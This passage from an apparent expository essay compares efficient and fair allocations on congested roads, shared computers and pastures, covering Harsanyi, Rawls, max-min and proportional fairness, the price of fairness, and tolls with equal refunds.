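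In the earlier example, 5,400 vehicles an hour are split between the direct road and the bypass. At the optimum, trips take about 22 minutes on the direct road and 30 on the bypass, a slowest-to-quickest ratio of 1.36. The marginal cost on the direct road is 1.39 times its latency, so the tighter limit on this ratio is 1.39. Drivers on the bypass take almost exactly as long as they would at the equilibrium, so on these roads the planner reduces total travel time while leaving almost nobody worse off.

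The limit on the slowest-to-equilibrium ratio fails when drivers have different origins and destinations, although Su and colleagues state that it carries over. Suppose the wide road in Pigou's example ends in a village lane, which takes x hours when its traffic is x times the number of city drivers. There is one villager for every 100 city drivers, and the villagers travel only on the lane. At the equilibrium all the city drivers take the narrow road, and the villagers' trip takes 36 seconds. At the optimum about a quarter of the city drivers take the wide road and then the lane, and the villagers' trip takes about 15 minutes. That is about 25 times as long, though every latency is a straight line and γ is 2. The villagers' slowest-to-quickest ratio is still 1, because they are all delayed equally.

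## Is an unequal optimum unfair?

A driver on the slow road could complain that other people making the same trip arrive sooner, and also that the trip takes longer than it would if everyone chose their own route. The first complaint compares the trip with equal treatment and the second compares it with the equilibrium, so a driver can have one without the other.

### Two baselines

At the optimum on Pigou's roads, drivers on the wide road can complain that others have shorter trips, but not that they are worse off than at the equilibrium, where their trip also takes an hour. If the wide road takes 1.8 hours, the tenth of drivers who use it can make both complaints, because their trip takes twice as long as the others' and 48 minutes longer than at the equilibrium. The villagers whose lane fills with city traffic can complain only that they are worse off than at the equilibrium, because the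 optimum delays them all equally.

On Pigou's roads, the planner can make all trips on a given day equally long only by sending everyone down the same road, which takes an hour. Compared with the optimum, half of the drivers would lose half an hour and nobody would gain. Philosophers call this kind of argument against equality the levelling-down objection. It doesn't fully answer the complaint of unfairness, because somebody decided who got the narrow road, and a driver on the wide road can reasonably ask how that was decided.

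The complaint about the equilibrium assumes that people are entitled to what they would get if everyone chose freely. That is doubtful on a crowded road. In the 1.8-hour example, each driver at the equilibrium adds an hour to the other drivers' total travel time, so a driver who moves to the wide road gives up a quick trip that delayed other people by more than it saved the driver. But the drivers who stay on the narrow road at the optimum still each add 54 minutes to the others' total travel time, and nobody asks them to leave. The drivers on the wide road have done nothing that the others haven't, yet they bear the whole burden of the improvement.

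### Is the equilibrium any fairer?

The equal trip times in a user equilibrium are a by-product of drivers switching to quicker routes. People with different trips can still have different trip times, and Su and colleagues treat such people as incomparable.

Players who differ also get unequal payoffs at the equilibrium. The herder who lives next to the pasture gets 25 and the distant one gets 4, a smaller gap than the optimum's 36 and 0. Identical players can also fare differently when there are few of them, as when two drivers take different roads in Pigou's example.

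In some equilibria, everyone is equally badly off. With Braess's shortcut open, every trip takes 2 hours instead of 1.5. A hundred identical herders at equilibrium get equal shares of 4% of what their pasture could yield. Equality is no reason to prefer the equilibrium in these cases, since the planner could give everyone an equal and better result at the optimum.

### A market with equal budgets

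In one kind of market, the equilibrium is fairly efficient and fairly even. Feldman, Lai and Zhang studied this market in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*. Users bid for time on a group of computers, and the Kelly mechanism divides each machine among them, but each user has a fixed budget and gets no value from unspent money.

Suppose three users with equal budgets share two machines. The first user values the machines at 0.9 and 0.1, the second at 0.1 and 0.9, and the third at 0.5 each. The optimum gives each machine to the user who values it most, so the third user gets nothing and the total value is 1.8. At the equilibrium, the first two users each bid their whole budget on the machine they value more, and the third splits the budget evenly. The first two then each get two thirds of their preferred machine, worth 0.6 to them, and the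 third gets a third of both machines, worth 0.33. The total is 1.53, or 85% of the optimum.

Feldman and colleagues use two measures of fairness. Utility uniformity is the lowest value that any user gets divided by the highest. In the example it is 0.56 at the equilibrium and 0 at the optimum. Envy-freeness is the value a user gets from their own share divided by the value they would get from another user's share, for the pair of users where this ratio is lowest. If it is 1 or more, nobody would want to swap. In the example it is 1 at the equilibrium, because the third user, who has the least, would also get 0.33 from two thirds of one machine and so envies nobody. Unlike uniformity, envy-freeness does not involve comparing one user's satisfaction with another's.

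In simulations with 100 machines and 5 to 250 users, bids settled within five rounds when each user kept switching to the best reply to the others' bids. The equilibrium reached at least 90% of the best total, with uniformity of at least 0.65 and envy-freeness of at least 0.97. At the optimum, some users got no machine time, so both measures could fall to zero. Bidding in proportion to preferences was slightly fairer than the equilibrium, but the equilibrium total was 30% to 50% higher.

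Much of this fairness comes from the equal budgets. With m users, anyone can spread their money over the machines in the same proportions as the other users combined and get 1/m of every machine. The equilibrium therefore gives each user at least as much as an equal split would, which is not guaranteed on a road or an open pasture.

The lower limit on efficiency is low when there are many users, and the worst cases are much worse than the simulated ones. Suppose 100 users like ten machines equally, and ten others each want only one machine, different for each user. At the equilibrium the total is 18% of the optimum. A later version, *The Proportional-share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, notes that efficiency has no lower limit if budgets and values can differ freely. In simulations where each user could use only five machines, fairness also dropped when there were 20 to 40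 users, a range in which bids did not settle. All the preferences were simulated, so the figures describe plausible users rather than observed ones.

### Not knowing which driver you will be

The best-known defence of maximising the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In his argument, you choose how to divide the traffic before you learn which driver you will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. On Pigou's roads, the optimum gives you an even chance of a 30-minute or a 60-minute trip, and the equilibrium gives you 60 minutes for certain. Nobody would choose the equilibrium, however much they disliked risk.

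A planner can carry out this thought experiment by drawing lots for the routes. Su and colleagues base their average-to-quickest ratio on this idea. The ratio is a driver's expected trip time before the draw, divided by the quickest trip time. In the 1.8-hour example it is 1.1, although the drivers who draw the wide road end up with 2.

In that example the choice behind the veil is much harder. The optimum offers a 90% chance of a 54-minute trip and a 10% chance of a 108-minute one, for an average of 59.4 minutes. You would accept a one in ten chance of losing 48 minutes to save 36 seconds on average, and a cautious person could sensibly refuse.

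Harsanyi can agree, because his argument concerns utility rather than minutes. Suppose the harm done by a trip grows with the square of its length. The expected harm is then 1 at the equilibrium and 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 1.05 at the division that minimises total travel time. A planner who minimises total harm therefore leaves everyone on the narrow road. On Pigou's roads, the same planner still sends 42% of the drivers along the wide road. Harsanyi's argument supports minimising total travel time only if each extra minute is equally bad. Many complaints about the 1.8-hour example may be objections to that assumption.

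Harsanyi also had an argument without a veil, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain with fruit. It works equally well with two drivers and a coin. In one scheme, both drivers get quick trips on heads and slow trips on tails. In the other, heads gives one driver the quick trip and the other the slow one, and tails reverses them. Each driver has an even chance of a quick trip under both schemes. Harsanyi assumes that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, so the schemes tie. He also assumes that the planner ranks prospects by expected utility. It follows that

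W(quick, quick) + W(slow, slow) = W(quick, slow) + W(slow, quick),

where W is the planner's score for an outcome. If it doesn't matter which driver has the slow trip, one quick and one slow trip score exactly halfway between two quick trips and two slow ones. The score contains no deduction for inequality, and the full theorem shows that it must be a sum of individual utilities.

Anyone who cares about unequal results can reject the tie, because the drivers always end up equal under the first scheme and never do under the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several writers who accept Harsanyi's condition when outcomes are certain but not when they depend on chance. They also discuss whether the theorem's utility numbers measure well-being, as they must for Harsanyi's sum to have moral weight. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that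 it holds for risk, where probabilities are given, but does not extend to uncertainty. A lottery over routes has known odds, but a forecast of how bad the traffic will be may not.

### Winners who could pay

Another defence avoids adding up people's satisfaction. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing different people's utility involves an ethical judgement. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, this undermined the older argument that taxing the rich to help the poor raises total utility. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks responded in 1939 with a test that counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

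Pigou's optimum passes the compensation test because nobody loses. If there are 1,000 drivers and the wide road takes 1.8 hours, moving to the optimum saves the winners 90 hours in total, and the losers lose 80. If everyone values an hour at £10, the winners gain £900 and could pay the losers £800 to cover their loss. If the winners still value an hour at £10 but the losers value it at £12, the losers lose £960 and the change fails the test. If the losers are poorly paid and would give up only £5 to save an hour, they lose £400 and the change passes.

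The test is therefore easiest to pass when the people on the slow road are poor. It replaces comparisons of people's satisfaction with comparisons of what they would pay, which depends on what they have. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions about equality require comparisons of utility and that economists should be willing to make them.

The test also requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, so the change can pass even if nobody pays and the losers are still 48 minutes late. If the winners did pay, the change would be a Pareto improvement and the complaint about the equilibrium would disappear.

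### Whose loss and whose gain?

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that maximising the sum treats a society as if it were one person. A person may reasonably accept a dull hour today for a better one tomorrow, because they get both. In the 1.8-hour example, no one person gets the net gain of 10 hours, and a driver on the wide road can object that other people's minutes do not make up for theirs.

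Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the principles whose worst position is best, rather than assume equal odds of ending up in each position. He meant this for the basic institutions of a society, but a planner who applied it to roads would choose the equilibrium in the 1.8-hour example, where the longest trip is 60 minutes, compared with 108 at the optimum. On Pigou's roads the longest trip is an hour at both the equilibrium and the optimum. If the planner broke the tie by comparing the next worst-off drivers, they would choose the optimum.

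Suppose the wide road takes 61 minutes. At the optimum, about half of the drivers take it and lose a minute each, while the others save 29.5 minutes each. A planner who follows this rule and looks only at the longest trip would reject the optimum, however many people would gain. Harsanyi (1975) made a general form of this objection in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, arguing that Rawls's theory would force society to discriminate against the legitimate needs of everyone who is fortunate in some way, such as in health or talent.

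Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree mainly about what the veil of ignorance represents, rather than about the right rule for choosing under risk. Rawls's veil represents reciprocity among separate people, and Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view. This seems right for the roads. An impersonal observer needs to know only the distribution of trip lengths, whereas Rawls asks whether each driver has reason to accept the plan.

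Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a measure that can meet Sen's objection that a sum takes no account of inequality. It rises with average utility and falls with the variance. A rough version for travel times is the average plus k times the variance, with times in hours and lower totals better. By this measure, the equilibrium beats the optimum in the 1.8-hour example if k is above about 0.14, but on Pigou's roads only if k is above 4. Even a slight concern about inequality is enough to reject a plan that saves 1% of travel time but makes some people's trips twice as long as others'. A k above 4 would be perverse, because it would favor making half of Pigou's drivers slower for no one's benefit. Epstein and Segal rule out such measures by requiring that the score rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

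### Does a lottery make it fair?

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked a different step in Harsanyi's argument. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. A planner could give it to the first person or toss a coin. If it doesn't matter which of them gets it, a planner who follows expected utility must rank the two policies equally, because both end with one person having it and the other not. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, since it gives both people a fair chance.

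On this view, a planner who always sends people from one district along the wide road treats them worse than one who draws lots, even if the total is the same. A lottery also leaves officials less room for favouritism, a practical advantage that Harsanyi's planner could value. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at the trial of a seaman who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that drawing lots was the fairest way to choose the victims.

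Harsanyi had two replies. First, if tossing a coin is better than just choosing someone, then once the coin has landed it should be better to toss it again, and so on forever. Second, people's lives already depend on accidents of birth, so it is unclear why an official lottery would be fairer than nature's. For roads, the second reply would mean that chance has already decided who lives near the wide road.

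Epstein and Segal answer that the past matters. Before the toss both people have equal claims, but afterwards the loser has had a fair chance, so a second toss adds nothing. If nature's lottery gave everyone a fair chance, another lottery may be unnecessary for the same reason. Their theory leaves open whether it did, which is hard to judge for house prices and commuting.

The lottery in Diamond's point explains why these drivers were put on the wide road instead of others, but it does not shorten their trip. Anyone who judges the plan by its results will therefore find the 1.8-hour example just as unequal after a fair draw as after an unfair one.

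### The same drivers every day, or a rota

The argument changes when drivers repeat the same trip, as commuters do. Suppose the 1.8-hour example repeats on 250 working days a year. If the same hundred drivers always take the wide road, each of them loses 200 hours a year and every other driver gains 25. Assigning the roads permanently by a single lottery would give every driver an equal chance but would not reduce these losses.

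If the drivers rotate, each takes the wide road one day in ten, losing 48 minutes that day and saving 6 minutes on each of the other nine. Each driver saves a net 6 minutes every ten days, or 2.5 hours a year. Measured over the year, the plan meets both baselines. Rawls's objection also loses most of its force, because each driver's losses make that driver's own gains possible.

A daily lottery is not quite as good as a rota. About three drivers in ten draw the wide road on 28 or more of the 250 days, and they lose time over the year compared with the equilibrium. Over ten years, only about 3% of drivers would lose time overall.

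Rotation doesn't help people who make a trip once, and it can't make up for being 48 minutes late on the day of a flight. Drivers for whom the harm grows with the square of the trip's length would also prefer an hour every day to the rota, even though the rota treats everyone the same.

Taking turns works less well when players differ. If the two herders used the pasture in alternate seasons, the nearby herder would get 36 in each season of use and the distant one 20.25, since each animal costs the distant herder 3 more. Averaged over all seasons, they would get 18 and about 10, compared with 25 and 4 at the equilibrium. The distant herder would gain, but the nearby one would lose more, so their total would be slightly lower than at the equilibrium.

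## How much efficiency does fairness cost?

A planner who thinks the system optimum is unfair has to choose another allocation, usually one with a smaller total benefit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) named this loss the price of fairness in their paper of the same title. It is the share of the largest possible total benefit that the players lose when a fair allocation replaces the system optimum. The paper calculates how large this share can get under two widely used rules, max-min fairness and proportional fairness.

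### Three links in a row

Suppose three communication links, each with a capacity of 1, connect four towns in a row. One user sends data the whole way, using all three links. Each of three local users uses a different link. Every user's benefit is the capacity they get. Each unit for the long-distance user takes a unit from each local user, so the total benefit is largest, at 3, when the long-distance user gets nothing.

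Under max-min fairness, the planner makes the worst-off player's benefit as large as possible, then does the same for the next worst-off without lowering the first player's benefit, and so on. The idea comes from Rawls. On the three links, each player gets 1/2, for a total of 2, and the price of fairness is 33%.

Proportional fairness uses a standard proposed by John Nash, under which moving resource from one player to another is justified if the gainer's benefit rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. When everyone has 1/2, taking 0.01 from the long-distance user lowers that user's benefit by 2% and raises each local user's by 2%, so the planner should do it. The planner stops when the long-distance user has 1/4 and each local user has 3/4. Taking another 0.01 would then lower the long-distance user's benefit by 4%, and the three local gains of 1.33% would also add up to 4%.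 The total is 2.5 and the price of fairness is 17%.

An allocation is proportionally fair if switching to any other allocation would produce percentage gains that add up to no more than the percentage losses. When the possible benefits form a convex set, this is also the allocation with the largest product of users' benefits. Here the product is x(1 − x)³, where x is the long-distance user's capacity, and it is largest at x = 1/4.

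The two rules differ more on a longer line. With 100 links, one long-distance user and 100 local users, proportional fairness gives the long-distance user 1/101 and lowers the total by about 1%. Max-min fairness still gives everyone 1/2, which lowers the total by almost half.

Other rules lie between these two and the plain sum. One family of rules raises each benefit to a power before adding. A power of 1/2 gives the long-distance user on the three links 1/10, for a total of 2.8. As the power approaches zero, the allocation approaches the proportionally fair one. For negative powers the planner minimises the sum instead, and the allocation approaches the max-min one as the power goes to minus infinity.

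### The axioms behind the two rules

Both rules generalise solutions to a problem about two players who bargain over a set of possible outcomes. Economists write down conditions that a fair solution should meet, called axioms, and work out which solutions meet them. Three axioms are common to both rules:

- No other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- If the players swap places, their benefits swap too.
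- Measuring one player's benefit in different units does not change the outcome itself.

Nash's fourth axiom is that removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice. The only solution that satisfies all four is the one with the largest product of the players' benefits. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom with monotonicity. If the most the first player could get stays the same, and the second can now get at least as much as before for every benefit the first might demand, then the second should not end up with less. The only solution that satisfies monotonicity and the other three axioms gives both players the same fraction of the most each could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

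One of the two disputed axioms fails in simple cases. If two users share one link, both solutions give each of them half. Suppose a fault then limits the second user's equipment to half of the link's capacity. Nash's solution stays the same, because the lost options were not in use. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution divides the link in proportion to the most that each user could get alone, which is now 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The second user's share therefore falls to 1/3, although the equipment could still carry 1/2, and the first user's share rises to 2/3.

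Nash's solution also has an awkward case, in which a player loses when the options improve. Suppose the best outcomes for two players lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (3/4, 3/4) and from there to (1, 0). Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both choose (3/4, 3/4). Now suppose the options improve, so that the best outcomes lie on a line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any given benefit to the first player, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the product is largest at (1, 0.7), so Nash's solution reduces the second player's benefit from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both players about 0.77.

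Proportional fairness extends Nash's solution to any number of players. Max-min fairness does the same for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of their maximum. With more than two players, equal fractions can waste resources. If two users share a link of capacity 1 and a third has an identical link alone, each gets 1/2, although the third could have 1 without taking anything from the others. Max-min fairness avoids this waste by continuing to raise players who can still gain in this way. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) credits Haruo Imai with axiomatizing this extension in 1983.

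Because units don't affect either rule, a planner can apply both without deciding whether one player's benefit counts for more than another's. Calculating the price of fairness does require that decision, because it compares total benefits.

### How large the loss can be

Bertsimas and colleagues measure each player's benefit as a fraction of the most that player could get, so that everyone's maximum is 1. With n players, the price of proportional fairness is then at most

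1 − (2√n − 1)/n,

and the price of max-min fairness is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

The bound for max-min fairness is exact for any number of players n, meaning that some problem reaches it. The bound for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number, and Cao and colleagues found the exact value for every other n.

| Players | Proportional fairness, first bound | Proportional fairness, exact bound | Max-min fairness |
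|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96% |

Four users sharing a computer can lose this much. Each user's benefit is proportional to their computer time, up to a maximum of 1. Two users each need half of the machine's time to reach 1, and the other two each need all of it. The optimum serves only the first two, for a total benefit of 2. Proportional fairness gives everyone a quarter of the time, because moving a minute between users with equal time lowers one benefit by the same percentage as it raises the other. The benefits are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a total of 1.5, which is 25% less than the optimum.

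Max-min fairness does worst on a different machine, where two users need a quarter of the time each and the other two need all of it. The optimum gives the first two what they need and divides the remaining half between the others, for a total benefit of 2.5. Max-min fairness gives everyone a benefit of 0.4. This takes 80% of the time for the two users with large needs, and the total is 1.6, which is 36% below the optimum. Proportional fairness loses nothing on this machine, since giving each user a quarter of the time is one of the optimal divisions.

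The efficiency loss is often well below the bound. On the three links, proportional fairness loses 17% and max-min fairness 33%, against bounds of 25% and 36%. In the market where three users with equal budgets bid for two machines, the equilibrium happens to be proportionally fair. It loses 15%, against a bound of 16.7%, and the max-min allocation would lose 21%, against 25%. On the line of 100 links, the losses are much further below the bounds, which are about 81% and 96%.

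### Why the loss can't be larger

The shared computer is also the key to the proof. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the proportionally fair benefits. By definition, the percentage changes in moving to any other possible allocation u₁, …, uₙ add up to at most zero, so

u₁/f₁ + … + uₙ/fₙ ≤ n.

If we divide the inequality by n, we can treat 1/(n·fᵢ) as the share of a machine's time that player i needs for a benefit of 1. The inequality then means that the machine has enough time to produce any allocation possible in the original problem. Giving each player equal time on the machine produces exactly fᵢ for each player i. The machine therefore has the same fair allocation as the original problem and at least as large an optimum, so its price of fairness is at least as high. To find the highest possible price of fairness, we therefore only need to consider machines of this kind.

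No player can need more than the whole machine, because each could reach a benefit of 1 alone in the original problem. This also means that proportional fairness always gives everyone at least 1/n of their maximum. A planner who wants the largest total serves the players with the smallest needs first. Suppose k players need 1/k of the machine each and the rest need all of it. The optimum is k. With equal time, the first k players get k/n each and the others get 1/n each, so the fair total is

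k/n + 1/k − 1/n

times the optimum. This is smallest at k = √n, which gives the bound.

If √n isn't a whole number, no machine can have exactly √n players with small needs. Cao and colleagues show that the original proof in effect lets one player have two different needs at once. If each player can have only one need, the worst case for three or more players has k players with small needs, where k is the whole number that makes the efficiency loss largest. For two players, the worst case is a machine on which one needs 73% of the time and the other needs all of it.

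For max-min fairness, let φ be the highest benefit that all players can have at once. If the possible benefits form a convex set, a flat boundary runs through the point where everyone has φ, and the whole set lies on one side of it. This boundary again describes a single machine, which is full when everyone has φ. Giving everyone a benefit of 1 would therefore take 1/φ machines. Since no unit of benefit needs more than one machine, at least 1/φ − 1 units must go unmet, and the optimum is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. The fair total is at least nφ, so the ratio of the fair total to the optimum is at least nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ). This bound is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

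The same expression gives the share of the best total that n identical herders keep at the equilibrium on an open pasture. Their loss comes from their own choices, and fairness would not lower the best total, since identical herders can share it equally. For a planner with full control who protects the worst-off player, the expression gives the smallest share of the best total that can remain, and the total falls that low only when players have very different needs.

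### Resources that don't divide and players who differ

Fairness can greatly reduce efficiency when the set of possible outcomes is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two possible outcomes may not be possible. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, either of two players can take the whole resource for a benefit of 1, or they can split it for a tiny benefit each. If the tiny benefit is 0.05, treating the players equally gives a total of 0.1 instead of 1, so the price of fairness is 90%. Two radio transmitters that interfere strongly with each other are close to this case.

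Taking turns makes the set of achievable average benefits convex. If each transmitter has the channel half of the time, both average 1/2 without any loss of efficiency. A lottery does the same for expected benefits, though one player still ends up with nothing.

Scaling every player's maximum to 1 makes sense if the numbers only represent each player's own preferences, but Cao and colleagues point out that it doesn't if the units mean the same for everyone, as with years of life gained from a kidney transplant. Without scaling, the losses can be much larger. Suppose one user would get a benefit of 1,000 from having a machine all the time, and nine others would get 1 each. Proportional fairness gives everyone a tenth of the time, so the total benefit is almost 90% below the maximum, compared with at most 47% for ten players with equal maximums. For n players, the price of proportional fairness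 can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n.

The two herders who live at different distances from the pasture are a milder example. If they can divide the seasons between them, they alternate under proportional fairness. The total payoff is then 22% below the optimum, the largest loss possible under Cao and colleagues' bound for two players with maximum payoffs of 36 and 20.25. Max-min fairness gives the same result if the planner compares each herder's payoff with that herder's own maximum. If the planner compared the payoffs directly, the distant herder would get 64% of the seasons, each herder would earn about 13, and the loss would be 28%.

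### Flight schedules that airlines didn't adopt

The US Federal Aviation Administration decides when each flight takes off and lands and which airspace it uses, and it has to revise the schedule when the weather changes. Delays added an estimated $10 billion to US passenger airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers have worked out how to schedule flights to minimize the total cost of delay, and they calculate that the savings could be large.

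According to Bertsimas and colleagues, most of these proposals went unused, ostensibly because of fairness concerns. The efficient schedules would clearly have benefited some airlines but might have left others worse off than under existing practice.

This complaint is about ending up worse off, which equal treatment alone doesn't prevent. An airline that now has short delays could also lose under a max-min schedule if the planner measures benefits from a starting point other than the present schedule. Suppose the planner counts each airline's benefit as the money it saves compared with the present schedule, and considers only schedules under which no airline loses. If the possible savings form a convex set, proportional fairness guarantees each of n airlines at least 1/n of the most it could save. Max-min and proportional fairness, like the price of anarchy, depend on which outcome the planner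 counts as zero. In bargaining theory, that outcome is what the players get if they fail to agree.

### Limits on unfairness for road traffic

In road models, the planner measures costs, and drivers with the same origin and destination are usually identical. Protecting the worst-off first then means minimising the longest travel time. If the travel time on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic and everyone travels between the same two places, Correa and colleagues prove that minimising the longest travel time makes the average at most 4/3 of the optimal average, however many drivers there are. They also show that the longest travel time can be minimised with all travel times equal.

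With curved latencies, protecting the slowest drivers may not equalise trips. In one example, drivers pass through two stages, each with one road that takes x² hours and another that takes 1.5x² + 1, where x is the share of drivers using the road. The plan that makes the longest trip as short as possible has four fifths of the drivers travelling for 1.6 hours and the rest for only 0.72. Its average trip is 4% longer than at the optimum. At the optimum, the longest trip is between 1.62 and 2.29 hours, depending on which drivers take which roads, so a careful assignment protects the slowest drivers almost as well without raising the average.

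Most work on roads instead sets a limit on unfairness. The constrained system optimum is the division of traffic with the smallest total travel time among those that keep an unfairness ratio below the limit. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002) introduced it for route-guidance systems in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*. They ruled out routes that were too long compared with the shortest one, using a fixed length for each road, such as its distance or its travel time when empty. On real networks, they found that this gave a lower total travel time than the user equilibrium and was fairer than the unconstrained system optimum.

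A fixed length can be a crude guide. The earlier direct road and bypass take 20 and 30 minutes when empty, a ratio of 1.5, so a limit of 1.4 rules out the bypass and a limit of 1.5 leaves the planner unrestricted. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) shows that the method is both efficient and fair if the planner uses equilibrium travel times as the lengths. This choice guards against drivers' complaints that the planner has made them worse off. In the example where the wide road takes 1.8 hours and the equilibrium trip takes 1 hour, any limit below 1.8 closes the wide road.

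The alternative is to limit the ratio of the travel times that drivers experience. The table shows the effect of such a limit on the direct road and the bypass at 5,400 vehicles an hour, where the equilibrium is furthest from the optimum.

| Limit on slowest-to-quickest ratio | Drivers on the bypass | Average trip (minutes) | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 30.0 | 0% |
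| 1.1 | 8% | 27.5 | 47% |
| 1.2 | 16% | 25.8 | 79% |
| 1.3 | 25% | 24.9 | 97% |
| None (the optimum has 1.36) | 32% | 24.7 | 100% |

A moderate fairness limit loses little efficiency because the last drivers the planner moves to the bypass save the others little more time than they lose themselves. Strict limits lose much more. In the example with the 1.8-hour road, the first driver on that road takes 1.8 times as long as the others, so a limit of 1.7 removes the whole saving, though that saving was only 1% of total travel time.

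### Halfway between equilibrium and optimum

On a large network, finding the exact constrained optimum is computationally hard. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, use a shortcut. They minimise a weighted mixture of the quantities that the optimum and the equilibrium minimise,

α · (total travel time) + (1 − α) · (sum of integrals),

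for many values of α between 0 and 1, and keep the best result that meets the limit. Each calculation is no harder than finding an ordinary equilibrium, because the mixture has the same solution as a game in which each driver bears their own travel time plus a fraction α of the delay they cause others. A toll equal to that fraction of the externality would therefore lead drivers to the same routes.

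Drivers in this game bear only a fraction α of the externality, so the argument that bounds inequality at the optimum gives a smaller upper bound here. If latencies are polynomials of degree m with nonnegative coefficients, the slowest trip takes at most 1 + αm times as long as the quickest, compared with 1 + m times at the optimum. To guarantee a ratio of at most β, the planner can choose any α up to (β − 1)/m.

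Jalota and colleagues show that some networks exceed the limit for any larger α, but most stay well below it. With degree-four latencies, a guaranteed ratio of 1.2 requires α = 0.05. On the direct road and the bypass, the ratio is only 1.06 at α = 0.05 and reaches 1.2 at α = 0.25. They therefore calculate the outcome for many values of α instead of relying on the formula. They also prove that total travel time under their method never exceeds its equilibrium level, a guarantee that Jahn and colleagues' algorithm lacks.

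On real transport networks, their method cut unfairness by 50% while raising total travel time at most 2% above the optimum. It beat Jahn and colleagues' algorithm at every practical level of unfairness and ran several orders of magnitude faster. Averaging the traffic on each road at the equilibrium and at the optimum worked poorly.

### Limiting the average or the worst case

Su and colleagues compared a limit on the ratio of the slowest trip time to the quickest with the same limit on the ratio of the average trip time to the quickest. Any plan that meets the limit on the slowest trip also meets the limit on the average, so the best plan under the average limit takes no more total time. On parallel roads it takes strictly less, unless both limits are loose enough to allow the system optimum.

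They tested this with the planners' usual latency formula on four networks, ranging from Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions, to Anaheim, with 416. The limit on the average gave a lower total travel time at every level they tried, except for one data point on the network for the Berlin district of Friedrichshain.

This advantage arises partly because the same limit is less strict when it applies to the average. In the example with the direct road and the bypass, a limit of 1.1 gives an average trip of 27.5 minutes if it applies to the slowest drivers and 24.7 minutes if it applies to the average. But in the second plan, drivers on the bypass travel 1.34 times as long as the others. In the example with the 1.8-hour road, a limit of 1.05 on the average lets the planner send about 5% of the drivers along the wide road. Total travel time falls by 0.8%, but those drivers travel for 108 minutes and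 everyone else for 57, which the same limit on the slowest trip would prevent.

The average can also be sensitive to a single driver. Su and colleagues give an example on Braess's network with the shortcut open and three quarters of the usual traffic. At equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and travels for 90 minutes. At the optimum, a third of the drivers take it and travel for 60 minutes, while the others still travel for 90. If either ratio is limited to 1.05, the best plan leaves the shortcut empty, and everyone travels for 82.5 minutes.

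Both ratios are 1 under that plan because they compare only the routes in use. If the planner let one driver use the shortcut, that driver would arrive in 45 minutes and hardly delay anyone, but both ratios would rise to 1.83. The plan also works only if something keeps all drivers off a route that would take just over half as long as their own.

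## Can players be brought to the optimum without anyone losing?

The optimum has the largest total, so the players who gain from reaching it gain more than the others lose. If they could transfer the unit that the planner adds up, some set of transfers would always make the move a Pareto improvement, leaving someone better off and nobody worse off. Drivers can't give each other minutes, though, so the compensation has to take another form, such as money, tradable rights or turns on the quick road. Something also has to keep the players from returning to the equilibrium.

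### Tolls and refunds

Suppose that all of Pigou's drivers value time equally and the planner charges a toll worth 1/2 hour on the narrow road, equal to the delay each driver there causes the others at the optimum. Drivers take the narrow road until x + 1/2 = 1, so half of them use it. Nobody gains by switching, so the optimum is now an equilibrium.

With the toll, every driver still bears a cost of 1. Those on the narrow road drive for half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour, and those on the wide road drive for an hour. The toll collector receives the entire gain. Half of the drivers pay a toll of 1/2, so the revenue is 1/4 per driver, and refunding it equally to all drivers lowers each driver's cost to 3/4. Drivers on both roads must receive the refund, because returning the toll only to those who paid it would cancel its effect.

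If the wide road takes 1.8 hours, the toll is worth 0.9 hours. Before the refund, every driver bears a cost of 1.8 hours, compared with 1 hour at the equilibrium. The refund is worth 0.81 hours, which lowers the cost to 0.99 hours. The planner collects nearly 49 minutes' worth of money per driver to save each driver 36 seconds. If running the toll used up more than about 1.2% of the revenue, the drivers would be better off without it.

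An equal refund can even help people whom the optimum harms. In the example where city traffic fills a village lane, the villagers' trip takes 15 minutes at the optimum instead of 36 seconds. With marginal-cost tolls on the narrow road and the lane, an equal refund to all drivers is worth about 38 minutes each. The villagers drive for 15 minutes and pay a toll worth another 15, so the refund leaves them better off. The city drivers' cost falls from 60 minutes to 53.

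### When time is worth more to some drivers

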